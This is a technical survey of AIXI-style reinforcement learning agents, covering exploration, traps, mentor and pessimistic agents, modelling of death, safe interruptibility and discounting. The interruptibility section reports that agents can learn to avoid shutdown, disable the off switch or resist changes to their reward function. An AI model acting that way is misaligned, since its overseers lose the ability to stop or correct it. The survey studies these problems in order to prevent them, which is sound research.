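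| Thompson sampling | When a randomly drawn hypothesis calls for it | Asymptotic optimality in mean | Any countable class, any effective horizon |
| Optimistic agents | When a surviving hypothesis promises more reward | Error bounds or asymptotic optimality | Mainly finite classes |
| Inq | With a probability that depends on what it expects to learn | Strong asymptotic optimality | Computable environments, bounded effective horizon |

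Lattimore and Hutter built the **burst explorer** to show that weak optimality is possible. It keeps a list of environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits its history. At step $k$, it also has a $1/k$ chance of starting a burst of about $\log k$ random actions. In its first million steps it starts about 14 bursts, which together last roughly a hundred steps. The bursts must keep growing because a short one can miss a reward that takes a long sequence of actions to unlock.

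**BayesExp**, which Lattimore introduced in 2013, explores more selectively. At each step it calculates how much it could expect to reduce its uncertainty about which environment it is in if it explored for one effective horizon. If this expected information gain exceeds a threshold, which falls toward zero over time, the agent follows the most informative policy for one effective horizon, much as a knowledge-seeking agent would. Otherwise it acts like AIXI.

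In the earlier lever example, the agent gives hypothesis A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. Pulling the left lever reduces its uncertainty by 0.13 bits on average, and pulling the right lever by 0.18 bits. AIXI pulls left because that lever has the higher expected reward. BayesExp, with a threshold of 0.1 bits and a horizon of one step, pulls right.

**Thompson sampling** draws a random environment according to the agent's current weights, follows the optimal policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero.

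The dogmatic prior shows why random draws help. While AIXI acts on that prior, the weight on the threat stays at 0.91. Suppose environments where the right lever is better hold 3% of the weight. A Thompson sampler eventually draws one of these environments, and the chance that it needs more than 100 draws is about 5%. It then pulls the right lever, which refutes the threat if the threat is false.

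Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits to each sampled environment for a whole horizon. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, the agent can receive a reward of 1/2 per step by staying put, or take a two-step detour that might lead to a larger reward. In the true environment, the detour never leads to the larger reward. The agent still starts it infinitely often and continues after the first step, when turning back would be better. With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing puts its value at least 0.045 below optimal each time. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues left that question open.

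**Optimistic agents**, developed by Peter Sunehag and Hutter, consider the environments in a finite class that the evidence has not ruled out. They find the combination of environment and policy with the highest value and follow that policy. If the agent does not get the reward it expected, that is evidence against the environment it chose. For deterministic environments, Sunehag and Hutter proved that the number of errors is at most proportional to the number of environments in the class.

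They later obtained bounds proportional to the number of "laws", which are partial rules that combine to form environments. If a world has ten features and two possible laws for each, there are 20 laws but 1,024 environments. Optimism over all computable environments at once would not work, because some environment that the agent had not ruled out would always give maximal reward for an untried sequence of actions.

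**Inq** explores by following what Cohen and colleagues call expeditions. An $m$-step expedition is the plan with the highest expected information gain over $m$ steps. At every step, Inq considers expeditions of all lengths, including those it could have begun earlier. It follows each one with a probability proportional to its expected information gain, up to $1/(m^2(m+1))$. Otherwise, it takes the action with the highest value under its mixture.

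Unlike Thompson sampling, Inq never commits to finishing a plan. It draws each step of a three-step expedition separately, with a probability of at most 1/36, so the probability of completing one this way is at most about 1 in 47,000. This small chance recurs as long as there is something to learn.

The proof that Inq is strongly optimal has three steps:

1. Inq's prior has finite entropy, which means that there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from each expedition therefore goes to zero, and so does the total probability of exploring.
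2. If even the most informative expeditions would teach the agent almost nothing, every other plan would teach it almost nothing too. The mixture must then predict the consequences of every plan almost correctly over any fixed number of steps.
3. With a bounded effective horizon, accurate predictions over a fixed number of steps are enough to choose a nearly optimal action. Since Inq almost always takes that action, its gap goes to zero.

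Inq's predictions, unlike AIXI's, become accurate even for policies it does not follow. This result requires a prior with finite entropy, which Cohen and colleagues obtain by penalizing complexity slightly more than AIXI does. The prior's weights can otherwise be any positive numbers, so a dogmatic prior can delay Inq's convergence but not prevent it.

Inq is not computable. Cohen and colleagues note that no computable policy, even a randomized one, can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. They left open whether an incomputable agent could be strongly optimal with an unbounded horizon, but tentatively suspected that it could not.

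### Gridworld experiments

Until 2017, researchers had studied most of AIXI's variants only in theory. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared approximate versions in small mazes. In the main setup, the agent started in the corner of a 10 × 10 grid and could see only whether the adjacent tiles were walls. One hidden tile gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 whenever the agent was on it. The agent lost 1 point for moving over an empty tile and 10 for hitting a wall. Each agent used a discount factor of 0.99, planned six steps ahead by simulating 600 futures per decision, and ran 50 times.

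Thompson sampling got a lower average reward than the approximation of AIXI and varied more between runs. Aslanides and colleagues gave two reasons. A Thompson sampler picks one tile, goes there and waits, which is a slow way to search a maze. The planner also looked only six steps ahead, so its plans could not take more distant rewards into account. Even in a grid without walls, 72 of the 100 tiles are more than six steps from the starting corner. The difference shrank when both agents planned ten steps ahead with 100 milliseconds per action, because Thompson sampling plans with one environment at a time and needs less computation.

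The approximation of AIXI effectively stopped exploring after about 150 steps. This made sense when it knew the maze's layout and was looking for a single reward tile, because it had nothing left to learn once it found the tile. But in a 20 × 20 maze with an unknown layout and several reward tiles, it settled for one tile and missed a better one.

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues repeated the main setup with Inq. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling performed about equally well on the 10 × 10 grid. On a 20 × 20 grid, Inq and BayesExp again performed similarly, and both beat Thompson sampling.

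These results are weak evidence about the ideal agents, because the optimality theorems assume perfect planning and the planner's short horizon explains much of Thompson sampling's poor performance. With a discount factor of 0.99, the next six steps carry only about 6% of the remaining weight, and it takes 299 steps to reach 95%.

### Early losses

An agent could act at random for its first billion steps, then switch to Inq, and still be strongly asymptotically optimal. For a finite class of environments, however, *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Exploration* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2014) bounds the number of steps at which a version of BayesExp falls short of the optimal value by more than a chosen amount.

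The bound is large even for small problems. With ten environments, a discount factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of one tenth of the maximum value, it allows about 180 million suboptimal steps at 95% confidence. The constant is probably larger than necessary, but Lattimore and Hutter also proved that, in the worst case, the number of steps any algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the number of environments. For the class of all computable environments, Leike and colleagues think concrete convergence rates are probably impossible.

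Exploration can also lose far more reward than it gains. Leike and colleagues describe a set of slot machines with many arms, where the first arm always pays $1-\varepsilon$, one unknown arm pays 1 and all the others pay 0. With 1,000 candidates for the best arm and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a sufficiently impatient Bayes-optimal agent pulls only the first arm and loses 10 points over 1,000 steps. A Thompson sampler tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 points.

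To show that the average loss per step goes to zero, Leike and colleagues had to assume that the discount weights are positive and decreasing, that the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$, and that the environment is recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent that follows even the worst policy until step $t$ and then switches to the optimal one loses a share of the remaining value that goes to zero as $t$ grows. Geometric discounting meets the conditions on the weights but makes recoverability very demanding, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment must allow ever faster recovery.

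### Traps

Many computable environments are not recoverable, and an agent stuck in a trap still counts as asymptotically optimal. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter regarded this problem as apparently unavoidable when learning in environments with traps.

Exploration makes the problem worse. Leike and colleagues point out that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap, because any of them might hide a large reward. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* develops this point into a result about exploring agents being destroyed.

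Suppose the threat in the dogmatic prior is true, and pulling the right lever leads to reward 0 forever. A Thompson sampler with 3% of its weight on environments that favour the right lever will eventually pull it. From then on, its gap from the optimal value is zero, because every policy then earns 0. AIXI with the same prior would keep pulling the left lever and earn an average of 0.3 per step.

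## Letting the agent be destroyed, guided or interrupted

The Thompson sampler that pulls the fatal lever illustrates a general problem. If an agent explores enough to be asymptotically optimal, and ways to destroy it remain available in its environment, then under one mild assumption it is eventually destroyed with probability 1. Researchers have responded by letting a mentor do the exploring, by making the agent assume the worst, and by studying when operators can interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption.

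### The destruction theorem

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* proves a result that applies to any event, including the agent's destruction. The result assumes that the true environment contains no heaven, meaning that no course of action has a value approaching 1. The agent may still receive the maximal reward infinitely often, but not almost all the time.

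An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps getting recognizable chances to cause it. The definition requires a computable policy, a number of steps $k$, a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ and a kind of situation that a program can recognize and that recurs forever. Each time the situation occurs, following the policy for $k$ steps must cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$. If no such combination exists, the event "becomes inaccessible".

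By the theorem, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment without a heaven, any given event will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible.

Suppose a robot passes a live cable every day, and touching the cable destroys it with probability 0.01.

1. Assume that the robot survives and touches the cable only finitely often, say five times.
2. Some computable environment $\nu$ behaves exactly like the true one until the sixth touch, and then gives reward 1 forever.
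3. The robot never makes the sixth touch, so its history is the same in both environments. In $\nu$, touching the cable would have value 1 every day. The robot's own value stays a fixed distance below 1 in the long run, because the true environment has no heaven.
4. The gap in $\nu$ therefore never goes to zero, which contradicts strong asymptotic optimality. The robot must keep touching the cable for as long as it survives.

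The agent survives 100 touches with probability 37% and 1,000 touches with probability 0.004%. For dangers that take several steps to trigger, the proof extends the argument one step at a time.

The environment $\nu$ can be arbitrarily far-fetched, because asymptotic optimality requires good performance in every computable environment. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. By never trying it, he gave up asymptotic optimality, as AIXI does when it stops exploring.

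The paper calls an agent incapacitated if its own destruction has become inaccessible, because an advanced agent in the real world almost always has some way to destroy itself. The paper acknowledges that the label does not always fit. A danger that disappears after a million steps also counts as inaccessible, but an agent that survives until then has lost nothing.

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that recur in a positive share of all steps. A robot that passes the cable at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on could avoid it forever and still be weakly optimal. But the known designs (Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq) all try everything often enough for the result to apply, even in environments that contain a heaven.

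Reinforcement learning theory usually avoids the problem by assuming an ergodic environment, where the agent can recover from every mistake. Researchers already knew that agents designed for sublinear regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard than sublinear regret, yet meeting it is still enough to destroy an agent. An algorithm that wrongly assumes ergodicity can fail catastrophically, which is far worse than the small loss of accuracy that often results from wrongly assuming Gaussian noise.

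### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Parents keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so the child might break an arm but not their neck. The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores under similar protection by letting a mentor choose its actions. The mentor could be a human pilot or surgeon, or an existing program that people trust, and it need not be close to optimal. The rest of the time, Mentee takes the action with the highest value under its mixture, as AIXI does.

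Mentee has a prior over environments and another over policies the mentor might be following, both with finite entropy. It defers to the mentor at step $t$ with probability

$$p_t \;=\; \sum_{m \ge 1} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \sum_{0 \le k < m} \min\bigl(1,\; \eta\, G_{m,k}/m\bigr).$$

Here $G_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, to gain from following the mentor for $m$ steps, and $\eta$ is a constant. The weights sum to 1, so $p_t$ is a valid probability. With $\eta = 0.1$, a single step expected to yield 2 bits adds 10 percentage points to the chance of deferring, and one expected to yield 10 bits or more adds 50. Inq uses nearly the same schedule, but it chooses its own expeditions and learns only about the environment.

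If the effective horizon is bounded, two results hold with probability 1:

- The probability of deferring goes to zero, for the same reason that Inq's exploration dies out.
- In the limit, Mentee's value is at least the mentor's. Its predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate, so it would notice if that policy were better than its own.

Mentee may also surpass its mentor, but no theorem guarantees this. Mentee is not safe overall, because it can still enter a trap when it acts on its own if its beliefs generalize badly from what the mentor has shown it.

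The paper tested an approximate version on a 10 × 10 grid. Reward tiles gave 1 with probability 0.75, and each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that gave −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, while deferring on about 7% of steps. The other learners had no access to the mentor's knowledge and explored until they fell into traps. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of Mentee's exploration schedule, but it does show that a poor mentor can be useful if it knows what to avoid.

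### Assuming the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) replaces the average over environments with a worst case, to reduce the danger that remains when the agent acts by itself. The agent lists environments from most to least probable until their combined weight exceeds a threshold $\beta$. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across the listed environments.

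Suppose three environments have weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The left lever is worth 0.5 in all of them. The right lever is worth 0.8 in the first, 0.7 in the second and 0 in the third, where pulling it is fatal. AIXI expects 0.69 from the right lever and pulls it. With $\beta = 0.85$, the pessimistic agent considers only the first two environments and also pulls right. With $\beta = 0.95$, it must also consider the third, so it pulls left.

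Such an agent would rarely try anything new, so it too has a mentor. At each step it samples one environment and one mentor policy from its beliefs. It defers to the mentor if that policy's value in that environment exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero.

Its safety guarantee concerns events that have never happened before. The proof uses the same kind of threat that makes a dogmatic prior harmful. For an event $E$, let $\mu_E$ be an environment that matches the true environment $\mu$ until $E$ happens and gives reward 0 forever afterwards. Until then, the two environments fit the history equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The weight of $\mu$ is also unlikely ever to fall far below its starting value. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, then $\mu_E$ will probably stay on the list, and any action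 that causes $E$ will have a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses something else or defers. Cohen and Hutter's bound simplifies to

$$P(\text{the agent itself ever causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \;\le\; \frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)}.$$

If $\mu_E$ has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping this probability below 1% requires $\beta = 0.99999999$. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first would help, because the weight of the true environment would probably grow.

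Nobody has to be able to recognize $E$, let alone describe it to the agent, but the agent's class of environments must contain $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every environment that a program can simulate within given limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can detect within related limits.

As with Mentee, the agent's value in the limit is at least the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. In exchange, it gives up several things:

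- **Asymptotic optimality.** If the mentor never touches the live cable, a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never will either, so it cannot meet a standard that would force it to.
- **Beneficial novelty.** The bound applies to unprecedented good events as well as bad ones.
- **Tractability.** Cohen and Hutter describe intractability as the price of the guarantee, although they hope that practical approximations will preserve it.
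- **Finite performance bounds.** No result limits how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level.

The guarantee also allows the mentor to complete what the agent has started. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, in a world where heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5. However high $\beta$ is, the agent eventually chooses heads more than half the time, and an observer will eventually become 99% sure that the choices do not come from a fair coin. The theorem only implies that the mentor will probably make the choice that brings the observer to 99%. Similarly, an agent could create a situation one step from disaster and leave that step to an unsuspecting mentor.

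### Death as missing probability

So far, destruction has been an event inside the environment. AIXI's definition allows another way to represent it, because AIXI uses a semimeasure, in which the probabilities of the next percept can sum to less than one. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die. If no percept arrives, the agent has no new history to act on, and the interaction ends.

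"Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence" defines death as the environment ceasing to produce percepts, and proves that this is equivalent to the agent entering a permanent state with reward 0. Any given policy has the same value in both cases. AIXI therefore values death at exactly 0, although no designer chose that number.

Suppose an agent can stay where it is and receive 0.5 at every step, or jump off a cliff and die. Staying has value 0.5 and jumping has value 0, so it stays. Subtracting 1 from every reward lowers the value of staying to −0.5 but leaves the value of jumping at 0, so the agent jumps.

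In ordinary reinforcement learning, this change would make no difference, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by a positive constant, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. If the designers had modelled death as an explicit state, its reward would also have shifted from 0 to −1, and the agent would have stayed alive. With a semimeasure, the ranking can change because the implicit reward for death stays at 0 when the other rewards shift.

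Martin and colleagues proved that an agent that knows its environment avoids any action leading to certain immediate death if rewards are never negative and some action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, the agent takes such an action whenever one is available. They tentatively suggest that negative rewards could work as a tripwire, making an agent destroy itself once it became competent enough to find a way. But they acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

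In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. Some hypotheses may just stop making predictions, which would leave the agent ignorant of what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider every way of spreading the missing probability over possible futures and use the one with the lowest expected utility, which they calculate with a Choquet integral.

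Their "perilous" environment shows how the two readings differ. A safe action gives reward 1. A risky action gives reward 2, but each time the agent chooses it, there is a 1/2 probability that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The table compares always choosing the safe action with always choosing the risky one, before and after subtracting 3 from every reward.

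| Rewards (safe, risky) | Value of safe | Value of risky if missing probability is death | Value of risky in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| −2, −1 | −2 | −1/3 | −5/3 |

If missing probability means death, the shift changes the agent's choice from the safe option to the risky one. Under the worst-case reading, the risky option leads by 1/3 in both rows, so the choice is again invariant to the shift. But the agent now takes the risk even when rewards are positive, because it assumes it will keep receiving at least the lowest possible reward. That assumption is badly wrong if the end of the interaction really is death.

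The two readings agree when the lowest possible reward is 0, as in AIXI's usual setting. The worst-case reading has a technical advantage when rewards can be negative, because a program can approximate its values from below under fairly general conditions. Wyeth and Hutter caution that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and leave open whether some way of redistributing the missing probability would be better.

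If the missing probability is a real chance of death, the agent becomes more confident that it is safe the longer it survives. Suppose it faces a 1% risk of death at every step. Its hypotheses include the true environment and a safe copy with the same percepts but no risk, and both start with equal weight. Only the agent's death would rule out the safe copy, and the agent cannot learn from that. Each step it survives multiplies the odds of the true environment against the safe copy by 0.99. After 1,000 steps, the agent favours the safe copy by about 23,000 to 1, although the risk at each step is still 1%.

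Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimated probability of death goes to zero along its own history, whether or not the true environment is safe. This limits on-policy convergence, because AIXI's predictions approach those of a copy of the environment in which death is impossible, rather than those of the true environment. The theorem does not cover actions that AIXI avoids. An agent that never jumps off a cliff gets no evidence that jumping is harmless and may keep believing it would be fatal.

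### Interrupting the agent

Operators often want to stop an agent temporarily, but the agent can learn to avoid these interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes in a warehouse and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. On half of its trips outside it rains, and a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Ignoring travel time, the interruptions cut the average reward for a trip to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors. A more capable agent might learn to disable the off switch.

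Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour rather than as part of its environment. A function $I(h)$ gives the probability that history $h$ calls for an interruption, and an interruption policy $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$ determines what the agent does then, such as stopping. The agent complies with probability $\theta_t$. If its own policy is $\pi$, its actual behaviour is

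$$\mathrm{INT}_\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) \;=\; \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}(a \mid h) + \bigl(1-\theta_t I(h)\bigr)\,\pi(a \mid h).$$

The policy $\pi$ is safely interruptible if, for every $I$ and every $\pi^{\mathrm{INT}}$, some sequence $\theta_t$ rising to 1 makes $\pi$ self-optimizing on the interrupted agent's histories. This means that the value of following $\pi$ without further interruptions converges to the optimum, so a safely interruptible agent eventually acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. In the weak version, the gap between that value and the optimum only has to vanish on average.

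An agent that plans for interruptions fails this test. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, a route's value is the plain sum of its discounted rewards, with each step's reward weighted half as much as the one before. The best route earns 1 per step and is worth 2, but it passes through a place where operators may interrupt the agent and make it lose a reward. If the agent complies at least half the time, that route is worth at most 1.75. A route that avoids the place earns 0.9 per step and is worth 1.8. An agent that maximizes reward with interruptions included takes the second route forever, so its value stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum.

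| Learner | Safely interruptible? | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes, strongly | Finite MDPs where every state is reachable from every other |
| Sarsa | No | Same |
| Modified Sarsa | Yes, strongly | Same |
| AIXI | Poor candidate | Computable environments |
| Modified burst explorer | Yes, weakly | Deterministic computable environments |

Q-learning and Sarsa are standard algorithms that estimate the value of each action in each state. Q-learning updates its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next. Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so forced actions lower its estimates for states where interruptions happen. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this by having Sarsa use an action drawn from its own policy. The positive results for both algorithms also require suitable learning rates and enough exploration despite the interruptions.

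AIXI is a poor candidate because it is not even weakly asymptotically optimal without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong instead adapted the burst explorer. Interruptions can cut its exploratory bursts short, so their version starts about 1,000 bursts in the first million steps, compared with 14 for the original. It can then obey interruptions with probability $\theta_t = 1 - 1/\log(t+1)$, which means it still ignores about 7% of them at step one million. With the original exploration rate, compliance would have to rise more slowly, and the agent would ignore about 38% at that step.

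The proof requires infinitely many long periods of uninterrupted exploration. This is a problem for an operator who relies on the button to keep the agent away from a cliff, because the agent could go over the edge during any of them. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether compliance could rise faster without losing the convergence guarantee.

Their definition also assumes that the operators have given the agent a correct reward function, and it places no limit on what the agent does before it converges. An agent that disregards future interruptions has no incentive to protect the off switch, so it could destroy the switch as a side effect of its task. The definition does not cover planned interruptions, such as a shutdown every night at 2 a.m., which the agent should prepare for by leaving its work in a safe state.

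Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, classifies the problem as one part of corrigibility, the problem of building an advanced agent that lets its creators correct the mistakes they made. Some of those mistakes may be in the reward function, but an agent can satisfy Orseau and Armstrong's definition and still resist having its reward function changed.

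## Changing how future rewards are discounted

In Hutter's definition of AIXI, the reward at step $k$ has the same weight however old the agent is. An agent could instead weight rewards by how far away they are, as people tend to do. The weight of a given step then changes as the step gets closer, and the agent may drop a plan even though it has learned nothing new. Lattimore and Hutter worked out which weightings cause this problem, how much reward an agent can lose because of it, and what an agent can do if it anticipates the problem.

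### The discount matrix

In the economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 discounted utility model, a reward's weight depends only on the delay before it arrives. *General Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) also lets the weight depend on the agent's age. At age $k$ the agent uses a discount vector $d^k$, whose entry $d^k_t$ is the weight it gives to the reward at step $t$. The discount matrix has one such vector for each age. Entries with $t<k$ have no effect, because those rewards are in the past.

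The last two columns of the table show how much a reward at step 11 counts relative to an equal reward at step 10, as judged at age 1 and at age 10.

| Discounting | Weight at age $k$ of the reward at step $t$ | Judged at age 1 | Judged at age 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric | $0.9^t$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power | $1/t^2$ | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 before step 100, then 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Moving horizon | 1 for the ten steps from $k$ to $k+9$, then 0 | 0 | 1 |
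| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+t-k)$ | 0.91 | 0.50 |

Geometric discounting with factor 0.9 suits an agent that has a 10% chance of dying at each step and does not care what happens afterwards. The version of Hutter's AIXI formula that adds up rewards until step $m$ gives the agent a fixed lifetime. The designers must choose this lifetime in advance, and it makes theorems about limits meaningless. Programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead use a moving horizon.

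Hyperbolic discounting fits some experiments on human choice. Many people prefer \$50 in three years and three weeks to \$20 in three years, but would rather have \$20 now than \$50 in three weeks. The hyperbolic weights in the table have an infinite sum, so an optimal policy may not exist unless the rewards fade over time. Raising the denominator to a power slightly above 1 makes the sum finite and avoids this problem.

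### Which weightings keep plans stable

Lattimore and Hutter call a discount matrix time-consistent if, in every environment, the agent has the same optimal policies at every age. They proved that this holds exactly when each age's vector is a rescaling of the first one. For every $k$ there must be a number $\alpha_k > 0$ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad\text{for all } t \ge k.$$

An earlier version of the theorem appeared in *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011).

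The condition is sufficient because multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. To see why it is also necessary, suppose a hyperbolic agent will have to choose between a reward of 0.7 at step 10 and a reward of 1 at step 11. At age 1 the first option is worth 0.7 × 1/10 = 0.07 and the second 1 × 1/11 ≈ 0.09, so the agent plans to wait. At age 10 they are worth 0.7 and 0.5, so it takes the smaller reward. Any matrix that breaks the condition gives some two steps different relative weights at two ages. If the later reward is 1, an early reward whose size lies between those two ratios will reverse the agent's preference.

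The theorem also yields a classic result that the economist Robert Strotz proved in 1955 for continuous time. A matrix is sliding if only the delay matters, so that the weight of step $t+1$ at age 2 equals the weight of step $t$ at age 1. If the matrix is also consistent, then

$$\alpha_2\, d^1_{t+1} \;=\; d^2_{t+1} \;=\; d^1_t .$$

Each weight is therefore $1/\alpha_2$ times the one before it, so the only consistent sliding matrices are those that discount geometrically, with factor $\gamma = 1/\alpha_2$.

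Under power discounting, an agent can become more farsighted with age without abandoning its plans. This is compatible with Strotz's result because the weights depend on the date of the reward rather than the delay. Hutter's result on ergodic MDPs depends on such a growing horizon, but a growing horizon can also rule out weak asymptotic optimality in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

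Conversely, an agent can discount geometrically at every age and still be time-inconsistent. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents whose discount factor changes over time. If the factor is 0.5 at age 1 and 0.9 at age 2, the discount vectors at those ages are not rescalings of each other, and the agent will abandon some of its plans.

### Postponing a reward forever

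In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, the agent can move up at any step to collect a single reward, or move right and receive nothing. The reward for moving up is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on.

An agent with a moving horizon of two steps counts only the current reward and the next one. At step 1 it compares a reward of 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step and moves right, intending to move up at step 2. At step 2 it compares 2/3 now with 3/4 at the next step and moves right again, and it continues this way forever without earning any reward.

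A geometric agent with factor 0.9 gives the following values to its options at the start:

| Steps waited | Reward | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.608 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.583 |

It plans to wait two steps, and it keeps to the plan because the passage of time rescales all the remaining values equally.

The two-step agent knows its environment perfectly, so its failure is not due to a lack of exploration. With values scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the gap between its value and the best value available in its two-step window approaches 1/2, so the agent is not even weakly asymptotically optimal.

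On-policy convergence survives a change of discounting, because the mixture's predictions of percepts do not depend on how the agent weights rewards. The agent may still mispredict its own behaviour, however. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent wrongly anticipates its own actions. AIXI plans as if its future choices will serve its present weights, so with a time-inconsistent discount matrix it would correctly predict the consequences of a plan that it was not going to follow.

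Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs often search to a fixed depth but rarely seem seriously inconsistent, presumably because few games repeatedly give a slightly larger reward for waiting.

### Procrastination in a simulation

*AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) introduced a browser-based simulator for AIXI's variants, including a chain environment in which a small immediate reward competes with a large delayed one. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) used such a chain to compare discount functions. At every step the agent could take a reward of 4 or give that up for six steps to collect 1,000. The agent knew the environment, so any poor choices could come only from its discounting or its approximate planner. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792, and always pursuing the large one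 earned 33,000.

The experimenters counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from what the agent had planned one step earlier. Geometric agents never took an inconsistent action at any of the ten discount factors tested. Hyperbolic agents were consistent at ten of eleven settings, either always taking the small reward or always pursuing the large one. At the remaining setting, all 200 actions were inconsistent. At every step the agent planned to take the small reward once more and then set out for the large one. It therefore never set out, and it earned a reward of 792.

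With power discounting, the agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally pursued only the large reward, earning a total reward of 15,412. Its behaviour changed as it aged, but Lamont and colleagues found no inconsistent actions.

Their test ignores changes to more distant parts of a plan. The farsighted geometric agents sometimes planned five moves toward the large reward followed by five small rewards, because the next large reward lay beyond the planner's ten-step lookahead. They never collected those small rewards. Cutting off a consistent matrix at a fixed lookahead makes it inconsistent, so it is useful to know how much reward an agent can lose through such small inconsistencies.

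### How much a small inconsistency can cost

Suppose an agent always takes the action that looks best under its current vector, and call its actual policy $\pi_D$. Its regret is the difference between the best value available at the start and the value of $\pi_D$, both measured with the first vector and without scaling. Lattimore and Hutter proved that

$$V^{*}_{d^1} - V^{\pi_D}_{d^1} \;\le\; \varepsilon + \sum_{k=1}^{t-1} \Delta_{k,k+1}, \qquad \Delta_{k,k+1} = \sum_{i \ge k+1} \bigl|d^k_i - d^{k+1}_i\bigr|.$$

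$\Delta_{k,k+1}$ measures how much the weights change between ages $k$ and $k+1$. Step $t$ is the first from which no policy can bring more than $\varepsilon$ of further expected value, as weighted at age 1. The 2011 version also had a term for the distance between the first vector and the one at step $t$, but the later version removed that term.

The proof treats the agent at each age as a separate self that passes control to the next. When self 2 takes over from self 1, the new plan is at least as good as the old one under self 2's weights. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the change reduces the value under self 1's weights by at most the total difference between the two sets of weights. Adding up these differences gives the bound.

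Rounding errors in a geometric matrix therefore do little harm. A long lookahead is also fairly safe. With a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is less than a quarter of the total weight for a ten-step lookahead and less than 0.6% for a fifty-step one. But with a factor of 0.99 and a six-step lookahead, the settings used in the gridworld experiments with AIXI's variants, the bound exceeds three quarters of the weight within the planner's lookahead, so a planner could lose most of the reward it plans for and still satisfy the bound.

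For the two-step agent that never moves up, the bound is 2, the highest value its first self could have in any environment. Its actual regret is 2/3.

No general bound of this form could be much lower. Lattimore and Hutter constructed agents that ignore the current reward and care equally about every later one up to a deadline. Leaving a path immediately starts a steady stream of rewards, which is slightly better if the agent leaves one step later. Each self gives up the current reward, which it ignores, for a better stream, so the agent keeps waiting until almost nothing is left. In a version with ten rewards of 0.99, the first self expects 9.9 and receives nothing, while the bound is 10.02.

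### Naive, resolute and sophisticated agents

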